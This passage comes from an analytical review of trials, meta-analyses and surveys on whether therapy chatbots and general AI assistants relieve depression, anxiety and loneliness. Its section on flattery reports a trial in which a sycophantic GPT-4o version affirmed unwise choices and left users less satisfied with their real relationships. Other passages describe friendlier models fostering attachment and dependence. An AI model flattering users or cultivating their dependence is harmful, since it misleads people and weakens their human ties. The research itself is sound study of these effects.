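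The participants also didn't need to be depressed to join. According to Shroff's article, about one in eight women has depressive symptoms around the time of birth. At that rate, only about 50 of the 400 participants would have had symptoms, or 25 in each group, and the rest would have had little room to improve. By contrast, internet CBT had an effect of 0.29 in the pooled trials of women who had depression during the same period.

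The maternal trial is therefore weak evidence against therapy chatbots, but better evidence against the idea that access to a helpful chatbot improves people's mental health by itself. Many people who use a general assistant are like the trial's participants in that they have no disorder and ask mostly practical questions.

Participants who used the chatbot more slept longer but were more anxious. Yesil points out that anxious people may have asked it more questions, or that its answers may have made them more anxious, but the trial can't show which.

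### Harms in the four trials

None of the four trials shows that a chatbot caused serious harm, but their safety findings are hard to compare. In the Limbic Care trial, 37% of app users and 38% of the workbook group reported an adverse event. In the Kai trial, 4 of 336 Kai users (1.2%) and 5 of 331 people in group therapy had a minor, temporary increase in distress, and the researchers reported no serious events.

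Limbic Care's researchers asked every week about any new physical or mental health problem, which could include a fall or stress at work, so Limbic Care almost certainly wasn't thirty times as dangerous as Kai. Rates of new problems were similar in the two groups, which is reassuring about common harms. No serious event in either group was directly related to the intervention.

Before analysing symptoms, the Limbic Care researchers removed nine people whose scores had changed by an extreme amount, five of them from the app group. This could hide harm. Some of the nine may have improved dramatically, but anyone who had become much worse would also have been removed, and a safety analysis most needs to include those people.

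Therabot's staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate responses, for example when the chatbot gave medical advice. If about 100 people sent 260 messages each, staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. At the same rate, a million users would receive well over 100,000 responses that needed correcting.

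The suicidal thoughts may have had nothing to do with Therabot, since many of its users were depressed. But the 15 interventions show how often possible emergencies will arise in a service for such people. Staff were ready to respond in the other trials too. Kai had a support team, clinical researchers monitored the events that Limbic Care users reported, and in the Rosie pilot a social worker contacted participants within 24 hours of a possible health emergency. These trials therefore can't show how often people come to harm when nobody is ready to respond.

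These trials were also too small to detect rare harms. By the rule of three, seeing no serious events among 336 Kai users is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.9%, even if the researchers followed up every student.

### The pooled evidence

A review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026, most directly addresses what language models add. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports its main results. The effect on depression was 0.21, and the effect on anxiety was 0.14, which was not significant. Fourteen trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months, and the trials reported little about safety.

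An effect of 0.21 is about 1 point on the PHQ-9. If 20 out of 100 people would improve without a chatbot, about 26 would improve with one. That is slightly fewer than the 29 for mental health apps in general, although the intervals overlap.

Other meta-analyses give more favourable figures. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29 trials of CBT chatbots. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, pooled ten such trials. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, separated scripted chatbots from those based on language models. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot.

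| Meta-analysis | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Medical Internet Research review, November 2026 | Generative (20 trials) | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Yuan and colleagues, November 2026 | 8 retrieval-based, 2 generative | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Gong and colleagues, May 2026 | 16 rule-based, 13 with some form of AI | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
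| Du and colleagues, December 2025 | Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues, December 2025 | Language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The figures for depression differ partly because the reviews cover different technologies. Yuan and colleagues call their ten chatbots AI-based, but eight of them chose from existing replies. The ten include the original Woebot trial from 2017 but not Therabot, Kai or Limbic Care. Their effect of 0.40 therefore mostly reflects an older kind of software. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists an 18-trial analysis as AI-driven, with an effect of 0.26 on depression. Those trials date from 2016 to 2024, so this result probably also reflects mostly older software.

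The participants differ too. Gong and colleagues accepted only trials of adults with at least mild symptoms, which tends to produce larger effects. They criticised an earlier review for including trials by Suharwardy and Kleinau, whose participants did not have symptoms at the start. Yuan and colleagues included both trials and described Kleinau's participants, who made up 487 of their 1,301, as having mild symptoms.

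Missing data may have inflated the average effect of 0.55. Of the 29 trials, 16 analysed only people who completed the study, and attrition averaged 22%. But the four trials with a low risk of bias had a larger effect (0.78) than the rest, so poor methods don't obviously explain the high average, though four trials are too few to be sure.

Gong and colleagues also tested their result by removing five trials that did not fit the general pattern. The effect rose to 0.65 and the remaining trials agreed more closely. They take this as a sign of robustness, but removing the trials that disagree will always make the rest agree better. The test would be more convincing if there were a reason to exclude those five trials other than their results.

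The type of comparison group explains the disagreement less well than one might expect. In this meta-analysis, chatbots had a slightly larger effect on depression against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49). This is the reverse of the usual pattern, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The active controls ranged from other treatments to placebos, so some were weak comparisons.

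When there are few trials, statistical significance can also depend on the method used. The review of generative AI found a confidence interval for depression that just excluded zero. A stricter method, which allows for uncertainty about how much the trials really differ, gave an interval from −0.04 to 0.46, which includes zero. It's therefore better to treat the result as a probable small benefit than as a proven one.

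A single small trial can also sway a pooled result. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an effect of 0.46, with an interval from −0.10 to 1.02. Removing the 70-person Woebot trial cut the measure of disagreement between trials from 87% to 60%. The effect in a new trial could plausibly range from −0.58 to 1.50, so the average barely helps predict how a particular chatbot will do.

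The best estimate of generative chatbots' short-term effect on depression seems to be 0.2, and the evidence for an effect on anxiety is weaker. Kai's results are better for both depression and anxiety, but they come from one trial that compared the chatbot plus human support with a waiting list.

### Whether language models outperform scripts

Early evidence suggested that chatbots that understand what users write help more than those that follow a script. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* covered studies published before the end of May 2023 and found an effect of 0.64 on depression in randomised trials, with larger effects for generative chatbots.

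Later analyses don't confirm this. Du and colleagues found a larger average effect for language models than for scripts, but the interval for language models was so wide that it included both substantial harm and a very large benefit. Gong and colleagues found smaller effects for chatbots that use AI than for rule-based ones, for depression (0.52 vs. 0.59) and anxiety (0.16 vs. 0.33). Neither difference was significant, and their AI category includes older systems that don't generate text.

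All of these comparisons are between different groups of trials, so differences in participants or controls could hide a real advantage for language models. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, note that earlier reviews often combined different age groups, interventions and controls. A fair test would randomly assign people to a scripted or a generative version of the same program.

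Woebot's developers ran a two-week trial comparing a generative chatbot with a rules-based one among 160 adults. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone (2025) concluded that, with suitable guardrails, generative AI could maintain the user experience and people's relationship with the program, meaning that the generative version was not noticeably worse. With 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. If a language model added 0.2 to a script's effect of 0.3, which would be a large improvement, detecting the difference would take about 800 people in total.

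The control in the Limbic Care trial was a workbook with the same content, rather than a scripted chatbot. Conversation increased use but did not improve symptoms. Similarly, Yesil's review of generative AI found that users engaged more with generative tools than with rule-based ones and found them more empathetic, but did not form a stronger therapeutic relationship with them than with other conversational controls.

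Defenders of language models can reply that these trials are out of date. Most were small, and many used models much less capable than today's. The maternal health trial began enrolling in 2023, and even the Kai trial ended in October 2025, so none of the four tested a model from 2026. A newer model may avoid mistakes that an older one might make, such as missing a hint of suicidal thinking, forgetting what the user said last week or offering everyone the same breathing exercise.

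The reply is a good reason not to treat 0.2 as a ceiling, and the Kai trial, one of the most recent and by far the largest of the four, had a clearly positive result. But it doesn't show that newer models are better treatments. A better model should help people who fail to recover because the chatbot misunderstands them, but more fluent replies may do little for those who fail because they don't practise between conversations, or because their problem is debt or a violent partner. Limbic Care users preferred their app to a PDF, but it made no difference to their average symptoms.

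A more capable model could also make the therapy chatbot less necessary. ChatGPT might do as well as a product built around CBT if most of the benefit comes from attentive conversation, but if it comes from structured exercises, screening and follow-up, a general assistant would have to provide those too. To find out, researchers have to test the two kinds of chatbot against each other. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, a pilot with 185 adults.

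## Randomised trials of general assistants

Few researchers have tested whether a general assistant relieves depression or anxiety. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a review from December 2025, found only four studies of whether ChatGPT reduces mental health problems. Two trials from 2026 compared ChatGPT with both a therapy chatbot and no intervention. Several larger trials measured well-being, loneliness and attachment to the chatbot rather than depression or anxiety.

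### ChatGPT and depression

Kuta and colleagues asked 60 adults to talk to the ordinary ChatGPT app for at least ten minutes, three times a week for three weeks. They told them to treat it as an AI therapist and discuss whatever was bothering them. Another 44 people used ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which looks for small practical steps towards what a person wants. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires. Positive numbers in the table mean that the chatbot group did better than the questionnaire-only group.

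| Outcome | ChatGPT | ChatMind |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| Depression (ODSIS) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) |
| Well-being | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) |

ChatGPT's effect on the PHQ-9, about 2.5 points, is close to the effect of unguided internet CBT against a waiting list. But of the four outcomes tested, only the PHQ-9 showed a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.02 (the chance of a difference at least this large if ChatGPT did nothing). The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance and did not correct for testing four outcomes. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by four, which gives 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. The effect was also much smaller on the ODSIS, a five-question scale that measures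 how severe depression is and how much it interferes with daily life. The estimate of 0.44 is therefore probably too high.

The comparison group is another reason to expect a lower figure. Kuta and colleagues call it "assessment-only", but they promised everyone access to ChatMind after the three weeks and told this group not to use a chatbot for therapy in the meantime. That makes it much like a waiting list. The group's PHQ-9 scores rose by 0.6 points, which accounts for about a quarter of ChatGPT's advantage, although the rise could be due to chance.

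Participants knew which group they were in, and most already viewed AI favourably. Some came from a wellness app whose parent company also owns ChatMind. About 40% of the ChatGPT group did not answer the final questionnaire, and across the trial people who liked AI were more likely to answer it.

In the ChatGPT group, 62% completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's promo code put some people off and that its fixed session format was less appealing. Some of the gap may also be due to overreporting, because ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done their session, while ChatMind recorded when people started one.

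Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition, to reduce the risk of distress. This left out many of the people whom a good or bad answer from ChatGPT would affect most. The researchers reported no adverse events, but only 36 people in the ChatGPT group completed the trial's final survey. By the rule of three, the true rate of adverse events could be as high as 8%.

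### The Nancy trial

A larger trial found a smaller benefit from ChatGPT. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to one of four groups for 28 days. One group used Nancy, a chatbot built on a language model specialised for counselling. The others used ChatGPT, received a mental health e-book or were put on a waiting list. The table shows how many points lower Nancy users scored than each of the other groups.

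| Nancy compared with | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.13 (0.59 to 3.66) | 1.58 (0.08 to 3.08) |
| Waiting list | 2.95 (1.54 to 4.35) | 1.90 (0.56 to 3.24) |
| E-book | 5.81 (4.38 to 7.23) | 3.35 (2.00 to 4.70) |

These figures also show how ChatGPT compared with the waiting list:

2.95 − 2.13 = 0.82 PHQ-9 points

That is an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations for depression. For anxiety, the same subtraction gives 0.32 points, or 0.09 standard deviations. Both effects are small and very uncertain. If the comparison of ChatGPT with the waiting list is about as precise as the comparison of Nancy with ChatGPT, the interval for depression runs from roughly 0.7 points worse to 2.4 points better.

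The same arithmetic gives a strange result for the e-book:

5.81 − 2.95 = 2.86 PHQ-9 points worse than the waiting list

A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. It's hard to believe that reading about mental health for a month does this much damage, and in the Limbic Care trial people with a PDF workbook improved as much as those with an app. Perhaps people who had hoped for a chatbot were disappointed to get a book, and rated their symptoms as worse. Perhaps the e-book readers who felt better stopped answering questionnaires, or there is an error in the data.

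Whatever the reason, Nancy's effect of 1.10 against the e-book is weak evidence of how much Nancy helps. The problem may also affect the other comparisons. If disappointment explains the e-book result, people who hoped for a new counselling chatbot and got ChatGPT may have been disappointed too, which would make the 0.82 points too low.

Taken at face value, the trial suggests that specialised training adds more benefit than the assistant provides by itself. Participants rated Nancy and ChatGPT as about equally empathetic, so greater warmth doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kuta and colleagues found almost no difference between the therapy chatbot ChatMind and ChatGPT, but their interval included an advantage of up to 0.46 for ChatMind. Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT, 0.44, falls within that interval, so the two results are compatible.

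The two estimates for ChatGPT, weighted by precision, average roughly 0.28, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.52. The pooled effect of mental health apps on depression is also 0.28. The ChatGPT average comes from only two trials, one with a suspect comparison group. In both trials, the people without a chatbot were waiting for one or had been promised one, so the effect would probably be smaller compared with usual care.

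### Personal advice and well-being

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job may not be depressed, and the PHQ-9 would not measure most of the answer's effects on them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of use in a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

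By then, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice on very serious problems, but 62% still did. These figures rely on what people remembered and chose to report.

Following the advice did not leave them better off than the hobby group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including depression and anxiety scales, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage over chatting about hobbies is probably tiny.

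People who followed the advice did improve more than those who ignored it. But the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so the difference may simply reflect who was ready to make a change.

Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether individuals deteriorated, which they defined as a rise of two points or more on two-question versions of the depression and anxiety scales, each scored from 0 to 6. Between 6% and 8% of people deteriorated in every group, including the hobby group. This offers some reassurance about common harms from a single conversation in which an automatic filter replaced any harmful advice, but less about rarer harms. If the trial's nine groups were equal in size, only about 256 people talked about hobbies, and the trial would probably have missed a rise in deterioration from 7% to 10%.

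One conversation may also be too little to change anyone's well-being. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers used Llama 3.1, an open model, because they could adjust how much it acted like a friend. They added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make it warmer, or subtracted the pattern to make it colder. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy.

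The friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. That advantage shrank over the month, and by the end friendliness had made no difference to emotional health, a score that combines depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Users' survey reports of feeling better after a chat may well be accurate for the next hour, but they aren't evidence of improvement a month later.

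People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). That is comparable to 0.3 points on the PHQ-9, which is too small to notice. The personal conversations may not have done any harm. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation with the AI. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters were doing about as well as this group, while the policy debaters were doing a little better. The researchers therefore suspect that personal conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

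### Loneliness

Many people who talk to an assistant about their feelings want company as much as advice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

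Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so these changes could be due to holidays or the time of year. People assigned to personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less lonely than those who typed, by a similar amount.

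Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so this could be because people having a bad month used it more. Voice users also talked for longer than text users (about 6 minutes a day, compared with 4), and Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent. Since the voice itself probably affected how long people talked, this adjustment could distort the comparison of voice and text, even though the researchers had assigned the voices at random.

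A smaller trial included a comparison group without AI. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI designed to be a supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Since texting a student reduced loneliness within two weeks, the trial's length alone can't explain why the chatbot didn't.

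The most direct way to test the effects of everyday use is to have people stop using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

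People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the two-week group had about a 53% chance of being less lonely than one from the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional state or wider well-being.

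Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT. An assistant could plausibly make people lonelier by replacing these conversations, even if nobody uses it as a friend. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore shows little about people who confide in ChatGPT, who might benefit more from a break or might miss their only support.

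Two problems weaken this result a little. First, participants knew what they had been asked to give up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Second, about 26% of the one-day group did not complete the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data, but reweighting corrects for the dropouts only if the participants' recorded characteristics explain who left.

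The benefit of a break also did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI. If long hours with ChatGPT were the main cause of loneliness among heavy users, those users would be expected to gain most from stopping. This result makes it a bit more likely that the pattern in the MIT and OpenAI trial comes partly from lonely people using ChatGPT more. However, people with older accounts benefited more, which fits the idea that the habit of asking other people fades over months or years.

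### Attachment and dependence

A person can grow attached to an assistant without getting better. Kirk and colleagues asked participants every week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. On a 100-point scale, people who used the friendlier versions scored 6 points higher than people who used the colder ones. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future.

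Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month, with much of the rise in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The feeling of being understood declined over the month. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had only one conversation, although again the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

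Attachment peaked when the AI's friendliness was set to 0.5, on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), and fell at higher settings, where the AI was more effusive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as the AI at a setting of 0.3. Models had been getting friendlier each year, so commercial assistants may be moving towards the level of friendliness at which people become most attached.

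Twenty-three percent of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning that they became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less. This isn't a diagnosis. The figure also means little by itself, because the researchers sorted people into four groups according to whether each of the two ratings went up or down. If both ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each group.

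The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative. About 4 more people per 100 showed this pattern with a friendly AI than with a cold one, and emotional conversations produced about the same increase over political ones. Combining a friendly AI with emotional conversations raised the number by about 9 per 100. Nobody knows how many of these people would develop a problem, because the trial lasted only a month and did not measure whether the attachment interfered with their lives.

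The MIT and OpenAI trial, by Fang and colleagues, seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues' trial, since people who discussed personal topics became slightly less dependent on ChatGPT than those who could talk about anything. The results differ partly because the two trials compared and measured different things. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised "reliance" by 9 points compared with political ones, but they measured it by asking whether people wanted to discuss their problems with the AI or had acted on its advice. Someone who spends a month discussing politics has less reason to say yes. Fang and colleagues asked whether people needed the chatbot and felt distressed without it, which is closer to what most people mean by dependence. Scores at the start of their trial were low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

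People can start to feel attached to an AI within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 adults discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They felt closer to it each day, whether it had no information about them, a memory of earlier conversations or a profile of them from a questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory made no difference to emotional or social health. An assistant apparently doesn't need a memory of its users for them to feel closer to it, at least over a few days or weeks.

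### Flattery and other relationships

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant that always agrees makes friends seem like hard work. They studied 1,364 US adults over three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no sessions.

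People with the flattering version felt more understood and rated the conversations as more helpful. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20). They spent as much time with other people, but they became almost as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. The AI's style made no difference to their general mood.

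The trial probably found a larger effect than ordinary use would produce. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery can do the most damage there. They told one version of the assistant to agree and removed affirming language from the other, so a commercial assistant would probably fall in between. Still, the effect appeared in people with no particular vulnerability, and it did not depend on how strong their social ties were.

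A less flattering assistant would also have to compete with a more flattering one. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Akbulut and colleagues also found a possible effect on advice-seeking. After five days, people felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice if the AI either had no information about them or remembered earlier conversations. This did not happen when the AI had a questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an AI with such a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. The study had no comparison group without an AI, so it can't show whether the conversations caused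 the decline.

### What the comparison groups can show

These trials answer different questions, and only some of them concern whether an assistant helps.

| Trial | Comparison | What a difference between the groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT v questionnaires only | Whether regular use of ChatGPT beats waiting, including any benefit from expecting to improve |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nancy v ChatGPT | Whether a specialised chatbot helps more than a general assistant |
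| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice v chat about hobbies | Whether advice adds anything to a friendly conversation with an AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly v cold AI; emotional v political topics | Whether the AI's manner or the topic matters |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice v text; personal v other topics | Whether the format or the topic matters |
| UBC | Chatbot v journal or fellow student | Whether a chatbot eases loneliness more than a brief daily task or a person does |
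| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks v one day without AI | How ordinary use, mostly for practical tasks, affects existing users |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering v neutral AI | Whether flattery matters |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Personalised v ordinary AI | Whether knowing about the user matters |

Luettgau and colleagues' finding of no difference is evidence against a special benefit from advice, but it can't show that talking to an assistant is useless, because both groups talked to an AI. If advice from GPT-4o and a chat about hobbies had each raised well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have found no difference between the groups. The result would have been the same if both had lowered well-being by 0.2 or if neither had any effect.

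None of these trials compared a general assistant with a therapist, a guided program or usual care, so they can't show whether people who use ChatGPT instead of seeing a doctor end up worse off.

### Untested groups and newer models

Some people use an assistant between therapy sessions, and UC Irvine is planning a trial of that use with 204 adults. Participants will be in individual therapy and will have been diagnosed with or treated for generalised anxiety or major depression in the past year. The researchers expect regular use of a chatbot alongside therapy to improve participants' mental health, which they will measure after four weeks and again four weeks later. In May 2026 the trial was not yet accepting participants.

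Its participants would be more like the people Kuta and colleagues left out, although anyone with a therapist has somebody who may notice if the chatbot gives bad advice. There still seems to be no trial of a general assistant for people with severe depression who get no other care.

Most of the evidence also comes from old models. The trials by Kuta, Luettgau, Fang, Ibrahim and their respective colleagues all used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a model of similar age. Zhao and colleagues studied ChatGPT as it was between May and July 2026, but they tested the effect of giving it up and did not measure depression with the PHQ-9. No trial seems to have measured whether a 2026 model relieves depression or anxiety, with the possible exception of the Nancy trial.

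## Surveys, usage data and reports of harm from everyday use

In the trials of general assistants, researchers chose who took part and often what they talked about. Surveys, company data and news reports cover people who use assistants as they like, including some who are too ill to join most trials. But none of these sources includes a comparable group of people who didn't use an assistant, so they can't show how users would have fared without one. Each source also misses certain users, which makes assistants look better than they are in some studies and more dangerous in others.

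### What regular users report

In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. 37% rated it very helpful, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful, and one person said it did not help at all. Most used it infrequently for support, with 36% doing so less than once a month and 38% a couple of times a month. About 6% did so almost every day or more.

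These ratings almost certainly overstate how often ChatGPT helps people who try it, because the survey left out those who had used it for support only once or twice. Suppose 100 people try it when they feel low, and it helps 50 of them. If 40 of the people it helped and 5 of the people it didn't help become regular users, a survey of those 45 would find that ChatGPT had helped 89% of them, although it helped only half of the people who tried it.

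A helpful reply is also not necessarily a safe one. Users praised ChatGPT for quick, informative answers and for letting them talk without burdening anyone. They complained about generic answers and the lack of a human presence, and some disliked replies that told them to see a professional. One woman described such a reply as cold and "official". Luo and colleagues think ChatGPT's built-in safety rules may have produced some of these replies, in which case a safeguard would have lowered the ratings. The users' comments date from April 2024 and describe models that are long out of date.

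Interviews give a better idea of why people keep using assistants for support. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used language models for support. Participants found the models useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social problems. Many based these limits on their own experience of therapy. People who have never had therapy may find it harder to tell when an assistant can't handle a problem. In the ChatGPT survey, 38% of respondents had never had therapy.

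In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed US users of general assistants over six months. They interviewed 18 people, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started by using the assistants for work, school or planning and gradually began discussing personal matters, often without noticing the change. One person realised how personal their use had become only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting.

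Participants valued an assistant that replied at once, did not judge them and helped them put feelings into words. They also said that they became dependent on it and that it confirmed only their own side of an argument. Some knew about these risks but kept using it because they had no good alternative. One could not afford a $200 fee for therapy, or even the reduced rate that an online therapy company offered. Apparent overreliance may therefore be a reasonable choice for someone with no other help, though it can still cause harm.

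These studies can show what kinds of experience occur, but they included too few people to show how common those experiences are. Vecchione and colleagues recruited people who already used an assistant at least once a week for their mental health, so they probably heard more about deep attachment and real benefit than they would have from occasional users.

### Before-and-after change in the Slingshot pilot

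A study that measures symptoms may not show whether a chatbot relieves them. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults who used Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. All had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start. After ten weeks, their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and their anxiety scores by 0.79. Both improvements were about as large at 12 months as at ten weeks.

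The effect of 0.93 is a within-group change, because everyone in the study used Ash, so it can't be compared directly with the benefit of an unguided program, which is about a third as large. The average PHQ-9 score at the start was 15.45, with a standard deviation of 4.95, so a change of 0.93 standard deviations is about 4.6 points. Control groups in trials of online programs have improved by anywhere from almost nothing to 5.4 points, so the chatbot could account for almost all of the 4.6 points or for none of them.

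The entry rule alone would produce some improvement, since people often join studies at a bad time. Suppose the people who respond to such advertisements average 9 on the PHQ-9, and that scores ten weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6. Among those who score 15.45 on average at the start, the expected fall without any treatment is:

(15.45 − 9) × (1 − 0.6) = 2.6 points

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Under these assumptions, it would explain more than half of the improvement.

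Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a control group limits their conclusions, but they point out that the improvement exceeds published estimates of placebo effects and natural recovery. Those estimates come from other studies that recruited people differently, and rates of improvement among untreated people vary too much for an average to replace a control group.

The average also doesn't show how many people hardly improved. A statistical model grouped participants by how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity changed together. It placed 57.2% in a non-responding group, 37.1% in an improving group and 5.7% in a rapidly improving group. The average change can still be large with this split. For example, if PHQ-9 scores in the three groups fell by 2, 7 and 14 points, the average drop would be about 4.5 points.

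At six weeks, though, only 10 people reported no progress on their personal goals, and about 80 did not answer. Even if all of these roughly 90 people were in the non-responding group of 171, about 80 others in that group must have reported some progress. The goals may have had little to do with symptoms, but this is a reason not to treat users' reports of being helped as evidence that their depression has lifted.

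The pilot probably also makes Ash look safer than it is. The researchers included only people who completed at least one later questionnaire, so anyone who tried the chatbot and left at once was missing. Of the 217 people with scores at six weeks, 5 (2.3%) had deteriorated on the PHQ-9. If 10% of the 82 people without six-week scores had also deteriorated, the overall rate would have been about 4.4%. The researchers excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, so neither figure applies to those groups.

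Software flagged possible crises in 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed the user to suitable help every time. They also checked 1,200 random sessions and found no crisis that the software had missed. By the rule of three, the software could still have missed crises in up to 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 in total. Three of the five researchers are current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth holds advisor shares in the company, and the fifth has received a research grant from it.

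### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

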